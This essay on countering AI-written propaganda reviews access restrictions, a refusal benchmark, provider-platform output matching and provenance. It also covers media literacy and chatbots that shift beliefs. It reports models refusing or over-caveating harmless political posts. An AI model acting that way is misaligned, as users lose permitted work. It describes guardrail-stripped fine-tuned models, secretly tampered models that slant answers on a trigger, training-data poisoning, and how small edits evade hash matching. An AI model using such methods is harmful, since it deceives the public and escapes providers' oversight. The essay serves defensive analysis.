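AI providers can restrict the use of their models by asking customers to describe their plans in advance, selling only to institutions they trust, limiting how much text one customer can generate, or blocking certain requests. At first, OpenAI reviewed what each customer wanted to do with GPT-3. In 2021 it introduced a faster, more automated sign-up, and it now relies largely on monitoring customers and banning accounts it catches misusing its models.

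Propagandists can get access to a model when its provider doesn't review users' plans in advance. Outlets had been publishing articles from the Bogus Bylines operation for more than a year by the time OpenAI reported on it. But advance review would probably have caught few professionals, because they can describe themselves as a marketing firm or a think tank, though it is harder for them to disguise what they ask the model to write.

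According to Goldstein and colleagues, access restrictions face a collective action problem. Strict checks cost a provider money and drive away customers, and they achieve little if propagandists can move to a less strict competitor. Each provider therefore has a reason to leave strict checks to others. Goldstein and colleagues thought industry norms or regulation might overcome this, and noted that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 had published joint guidelines in 2022. But even if every provider cooperated, the restrictions would fail once an open-weight model was as good and as easy to use.

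In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) measured how much providers differ. Every week they collect claims from media and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments, select harmful ones that a fact-check has not found to be true, and ask models to write social media posts promoting them. The requests range from a plain instruction to one that asks the model to play a news influencer or campaigner. A model's integrity score is the percentage of responses in which it neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. As a control, they also asked for posts about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

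| Provider | Models tested | Integrity score (%) | Wrote posts on harmless facts as asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 87–91 | 70–72 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 75 | 88 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 46–56 | 95–97 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33–38 | 96 |
| Google | 3 | 22–36 | 97–100 |
| Meta | 1 | 34 | 91 |
| Z.ai | 1 | 24 | 99 |
| Mistral | 3 | 9–12 | 95–97 |

The results from July 2026 show the collective action problem. When Anthropic's models refuse to write a post, a propagandist can get it from Mistral's, which often add invented details that make the claim more harmful. The plain instruction worked best across the models, so the propagandist doesn't need a clever request.

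High scores have several causes. Anthropic's models were also reluctant to write about harmless political facts, or added so many caveats that the response did not count. DeepSeek's faster model wrote 96% of the harmless posts but only 18% of those on well-documented facts that the Chinese government dislikes, so some of its refusals reflect censorship. The benchmark tests only what a model will write. A provider with a permissive model could still notice hundreds of similar requests and close the account. This may be the better approach, because a single request from a propagandist can look identical to one from a citizen who believes the claim.

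### Models that nobody monitors

Providers cannot close the account of someone who runs a model on their own computer. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested four models small enough for consumer hardware, including one that Google built into its Chrome browser. Each played eight political characters, from a sarcastic far-right one to an empathetic moderate, and replied to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The models stayed in character well and became more extreme when they answered a counterargument. Olejnik concluded that defenders should focus less on restricting models and more on detecting campaigns, perhaps by looking for accounts whose views and style are suspiciously consistent.

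One of the four models in Olejnik's study also graded all the replies, with no human check, and the study did not measure whether the replies would persuade anyone. But it shows that a small group could produce political comments in bulk without any provider's permission.

At least one large operation, CopyCop, seems to have done this. CopyCop is a network of fake news sites that spreads pro-Russian stories. Insikt Group, a team of threat analysts, had concluded that its operators ran "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3, fine-tuned to stop refusing requests, on their own servers. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) examined 2,646 of the network's French articles from 84 sites and found traces of the instructions to the model on 50 of those sites. One article included the model's checklist of ten completed tasks, among them condemning President Macron and speaking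 positively of Putin.

Language models tend to change AI text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. To find out which model had written the articles, the researchers had seven models rewrite both CopyCop's articles and genuine French journalism. All three Llama models that Insikt Group suspected made fewer changes to CopyCop's articles, but so did two other models, and the effect was strongest for one from Mistral. The test therefore supports the theory that CopyCop used Llama 3 but does not prove it. The operators may also have used Mistral's models, which are open-weight like Llama 3.

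Access restrictions still have some value. OpenAI caught the operators of Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines relying on ChatGPT, although Olejnik argued that covert operations can't reliably depend on another company's servers. Many propagandists evidently prefer a convenient commercial product to a safer one they would have to set up themselves. But those who lose their accounts can switch to a slightly worse open-weight model, which Musser's estimates suggest would cost them little.

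### Release norms and model theft

Developers could agree on norms for releasing models, such as reviewing the risks first or releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Goldstein and colleagues thought such norms could keep future models from propagandists but would concentrate power in fewer companies, and open-weight developers could ignore them. Many have continued to publish their models, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. Even a gap of years might not matter much for propaganda, since GPT-3, released in 2020, could already match human propagandists with a little human help.

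The last mitigation at this stage is better security against theft and tampering. Goldstein and colleagues saw no obvious downside, and each company can improve its own security without waiting for others. But stealing a private model helps a propagandist only if it is better for propaganda than the free ones, and none of the operations that OpenAI described in 2026 needed a stolen model. Tampering could be more useful, because an attacker who secretly altered a popular model could make it slant its answers whenever a user mentioned a particular politician. The propaganda would then reach the provider's customers without any fake accounts.

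## Limiting how AI content spreads and whom it persuades

A propagandist with a model still has to get its text in front of people. Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, said in remarks KQED published in 2024 that AI doesn't solve this distribution problem. Four of the framework's mitigations apply to this stage, content dissemination, and two apply to belief formation. Goldstein and colleagues thought the measures most likely to slow AI propaganda might be those that work against all propaganda.

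### Matching posts to the model that wrote them

Social media platforms are unlikely to ban AI text altogether, because companies use it for customer service and comedians use it for parody. To act only against deceptive accounts, platforms need to know which posts come from an AI-written campaign, and statistical detectors can't reliably tell from a short post. The AI provider has better evidence, because it can keep a record of what its model wrote. Goldstein and colleagues proposed combining the two companies' knowledge:

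1. The provider stores its model's output and notes which customer requested it.
2. The platform sends the provider posts that it finds suspicious.
3. The provider searches its records for the same text.
4. If there is a match, the provider looks up what else that customer generated, and the platform searches for accounts that posted it.

A provider could therefore start with five suspicious accounts and find hundreds that nobody had noticed. This monitoring also doesn't burden honest customers the way advance checks do, and the provider can keep its methods secret.

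Checking whether a provider's model produced a text is easy to evade if the provider looks only for exact matches. Providers would probably compare hashes, short fingerprints computed from a text, and changing one comma produces a different hash. Searching for similar text catches small edits but also produces false matches, since thousands of people may write nearly the same sentence about a war or a politician. Goldstein and colleagues thought investigators could still link a large campaign to a model, because many near matches are stronger evidence than one. But the method misses text from open-weight models, which leave no record with any provider. Platforms also can't read encrypted messages on WhatsApp, and lightly moderated platforms such as Gab are unlikely to help.

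The authors saw few obvious downsides as long as detection was accurate. They overlooked the loss of privacy, since the provider would have to store all its customers' conversations and search them on behalf of other companies.

Companies share information, but the public cases involve tips between investigators rather than routine matching. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta both acted against Stoic, an Israeli firm that had used OpenAI's models to write comments for Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a public report by Anthropic helped OpenAI link an operation on Anthropic's models to one OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. The case closest to the proposed exchange concerned fraud. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation into scammers in Cambodia, and OpenAI then passed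 further signals to other companies and the authorities. Encryption evidently doesn't prevent all cooperation, because a platform that can't read messages can still see how accounts behave and receive user complaints.

### The loss of outside investigators

Platforms and AI providers also get leads from academics and governments, but many of these sources in the United States have disappeared. One was the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked when she co-wrote the 2023 report. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported in June 2024 that DiResta had left after her contract was not renewed, that other staff had been told to look for new jobs, and that the group would no longer study elections. Conservative groups had sued the observatory and its researchers three times, alleging that they had helped the government censor speech, and the defense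 cost Stanford millions of dollars. A Republican-led House committee had also subpoenaed documents. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said its work would continue under new leadership. In a statement quoted by NPR (2024), DiResta and the observatory's founder, Alex Stamos, called the attacks on their research politically motivated.

The federal government then closed or reduced its own units. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 because Congress had not extended its mandate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that replaced it in April 2025, accusing it of censorship and wasting money, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. In February 2025, the Department of Justice disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force in its *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations,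 and Sentencing* (2025), citing more pressing priorities and the risk of "weaponization". The first Trump administration had set it up to police influence campaigns by Russia and other countries (Fortune, 2025).

The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on such campaigns, followed in August. The government moved it into the National Intelligence Council, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). The *Fact Sheet* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) called the center redundant because other intelligence units already did its work. It also accused the center and its predecessors of helping to suppress free speech, citing contacts with Twitter, Facebook and Google before Twitter removed a 2020 news story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, a commentary opposing the decision,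 replied that the center had never recommended censoring a source and had warned about Iranian efforts to harm Trump as well as Russian efforts to help him.

Some of the center's analysis continues elsewhere. But one of ODNI's main objections was to the center's relationship with social media companies, so its successors are less likely to pass leads to platforms.

Independent researchers have lost access to data as well. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow how posts spread. Meta's replacement is open to fewer people. The European Union, however, requires large platforms to give researchers data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. In the United States, the companies now do much of the detecting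 and decide what to publish.

### Proof of personhood

Platforms could require users to prove that they are human, for example by solving a puzzle or taking a live video of themselves. Goldstein and colleagues had in mind operations in which a program uses a language model to write a harmless post every few hours and publishes it. These posts make the account look like an ordinary person's, and the propagandist logs in only occasionally to add something political. Regular checks would force someone to attend to each account, so automation would save much less work.

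The checks don't stop someone from copying text from a chatbot and posting it by hand. Organizations such as the Internet Research Agency can also hire people cheaply to pass the checks, and Dark Clark's local employees would have passed any check. The checks also don't apply to fake news sites or to emails such as the ones Bogus Bylines sent to editors.

Strict checks could endanger people who have good reasons to be anonymous, such as dissidents. A propagandist who passes one may also seem more trustworthy, a risk that Goldstein and colleagues called underexplored. Twitter created a similar risk in November 2022, when it began selling the blue check mark that had once indicated a verified identity. The European Commission fined X in 2025, partly for misleading users in this way.

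*Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, proposes a way to limit accounts without exposing people's identities. Adler had attended the 2021 workshop, and DiResta was a co-author of the paper. Under the proposal, an issuer, such as a government, gives each person only one digital credential. When the holder joins a website, cryptography proves that the credential is valid without revealing whose it is. The website sees a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but differs on every other, so it can limit each person to one account and keep out anyone it has banned. Neither the websites nor the issuer can use the credential to track the person across sites.

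This would be more useful against influence operations than a simple test of humanness, because it limits how many people one operator can pretend to be. The marketing firm with 20,000 invented comments would need 20,000 credentials. If people lent theirs for $5 each, the firm would have to spend $100,000 on a campaign whose text costs almost nothing. That might deter a small firm but not a government. The proposal acknowledges that people could sell or lend their credentials, and that issuers could gain a lot of power over who can take part online.

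The best-known deployment is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It scans people's irises with a metal sphere called an Orb to prevent anyone from registering twice, and in many countries it has paid people in cryptocurrency for the scans. World had verified more than 12 million people by May 2025, a small fraction of social media users, so a platform that accepted only its credential would exclude nearly everyone. In 2024 Spain ordered World to stop collecting data, and in 2025 Brazil banned it from paying for scans.

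### Public comments

Public agencies, companies and newsrooms can also guard against fake submissions when they ask the public for comments or tips. The report's main example is the 2017 consultation on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Internet providers funded 8.5 million fake comments against it. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, including more than 7.7 million in favor of the rule from one college student. Neither side needed a language model, though one would have made the providers' template comments much harder to recognize.

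Many American agencies assume that public comments are genuine and don't check them. Goldstein and colleagues cite a government audit in which, at some agencies, up to 30% of the people whose email addresses appeared on comments said they had not written them. They suggest stronger identity checks, a legal duty to vet comments, or criminal penalties for organizations that impersonate the public. Any of these measures could discourage real people from commenting. The Administrative Conference of the United States, an official advisory body, had avoided proposing sweeping changes, partly because AI can help people who would struggle to write a comment themselves.

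The campaign against Southern California's gas appliance rules sent the region's air-quality agency 20,000 comments through CiviClick. According to the Los Angeles Times, the agency contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, and at least three said they had not written to it. The sample is too small to show how many of the comments were fake. A resident who opposed the rules and let the software write a letter was taking part legitimately, but that letter would look the same as one sent in a stranger's name. An agency therefore needs to check whether the named person agreed to the comment, which AI detectors can't do.

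Contacting a random sample of the listed commenters before a vote would be cheap and would not burden anyone else. If 200 people replied and 60 denied writing their comments, officials would know the count was unreliable, although people who reply may differ from those who don't. Officials could also judge comments by their arguments and ignore how many there are. This is easier for a technical agency than for a board of local politicians, who have reason to care how many voters object.

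### Signed files and copied text

Content provenance helps honest publishers prove where their material came from, rather than trying to detect AI content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of software companies, hardware makers and publishers. Under this standard, a camera records the time and device when it takes a photograph, adds a hash of the image, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Editing software adds a signed entry for each change. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate, and recompute the hash to see whether someone has altered the image since.

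Goldstein and colleagues considered this promising for files but of little use for AI text. A word processor can sign a document, but the signed record is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a social media post. They thought that tracking raw text everywhere might require changing the web's basic protocols, and that including authors' names would threaten anonymous speech.

A newer version of the C2PA standard hides the signed record in the text itself as invisible characters, which can survive copying and pasting. But a simple program can delete them, and if someone changes a word, the text no longer matches the hash in the record. Publishers could use the record to show that an article is theirs. It won't expose propagandists, because they can post text without one, as almost everyone else does.

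Adoption has gone further for images. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs the photos it takes, several camera makers offer signing, and OpenAI attaches provenance records to the images its models make. Platforms are often the weakest point. When the Washington Post uploaded a signed AI video to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers it was artificial, in a notice in the video's description. A 2025 California law requires large platforms to show provenance data from 2027, but the state's AI transparency rules cover images, video and audio, not text. Signing can also fail in the camera. Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not taken.

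### Media literacy and general distrust

The two remaining mitigations try to make audiences harder to fool. Schools, governments and other institutions can teach people to check claims and recognize slanted reporting. These skills work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the text. Goldstein and colleagues were more doubtful about lessons in spotting fake accounts, because these often teach people to look for repetitive posts or a lack of personal details, which a model can easily avoid. They also worried that telling people any account might be a bot would encourage them to dismiss everyone they disagree with.

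In a 2024 meta-analysis, *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, Huang, Jia and Yu combined 49 experiments with about 81,000 participants and found that training made people better, on average, at telling true from false information. But this ability, usually called discernment, can improve even when people believe fewer true stories, which is the harm the report warned of. Suppose a lesson reduces the share of false stories a reader believes from 40% to 25%, and the share of true stories from 70% to 65%. Discernment improves because the gap between the two shares grows from 30 to 40 points. But if 95 of every 100 stories the reader sees are true, then per 100 stories the reader stops believing fewer than one false story and almost five true ones.

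Emma Hoes and colleagues found this side effect in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, published in 2024. They tested fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation in three experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three approaches made people less likely to believe false claims but also more sceptical of true ones. This justifies the concern raised in the report, although the harm depends on what people are taught. In another 2024 experiment, Sacha Altay and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 Americans tips for recognizing reliable news, which made them better at telling true news from false and increased their trust in traditional media.

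Neither kind of lesson helps much when an operation uses true material. A careful reader could have checked the facts in the International Burke Institute's copied articles without learning that Russians were promoting the site.

### Chatbots that correct beliefs

AI tools could do some of this checking for readers. Goldstein and colleagues imagined browser extensions that label fake accounts, search tools that show a claim's context, and models that explain the flaws in a persuasive argument and cite their sources. They thought well-built tools could have a big impact, but warned that people might rely on them too much or choose ones that confirm their opinions. They also expected platforms to favor their own tools over independent ones. X, for example, now lets users ask its owner's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true.

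The best evidence that chatbots can help came a year after the report. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, Science, 2024) tested 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group that discussed something else, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false. The result was notable because many researchers had thought that evidence hardly affects people who believe conspiracy theories.

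The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. A version without safeguards increased belief about as much as it reduced it, and the ordinary version gave similar results. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Conversation with AI therefore promotes accurate beliefs only when whoever controls the model wants it to. A defender also has to get people to start the conversation, and someone who has no doubts about a post has little reason to ask a chatbot about it.

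### Propaganda in chatbots' answers

A chatbot that people use to check claims may have been trained on propaganda. Quelle and colleagues summarize a 2026 study in Nature by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which found that major models rate governments more favorably when users ask in the language of a country that tightly controls its media. Waight and colleagues trace this to state-controlled media in the training data. Such governments can influence models without targeting AI companies, because developers collect whatever text is available in a language, and censorship has already removed much of the criticism.

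Russia's Pravda network may be a deliberate attempt at something similar. Its roughly 150 websites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 but get few visitors, so some researchers suspect that the sites are really meant for the software that collects text for chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

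Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review later that year. They put 13 questions to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They concluded that the chatbots used these sites because better sources were lacking, and that there was little evidence of successful manipulation.

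The two audits measured different things. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed that a claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. Its figure reasonably estimates how chatbots respond to someone who already believes or wants to spread the claim. The lower figure is probably closer to what happens when someone asks a neutral question, though 13 questions are too few to be sure. If Alyukov and colleagues are right about the cause, chatbots are most likely to repeat propaganda about obscure or very recent events, which are also the hardest for readers to check.
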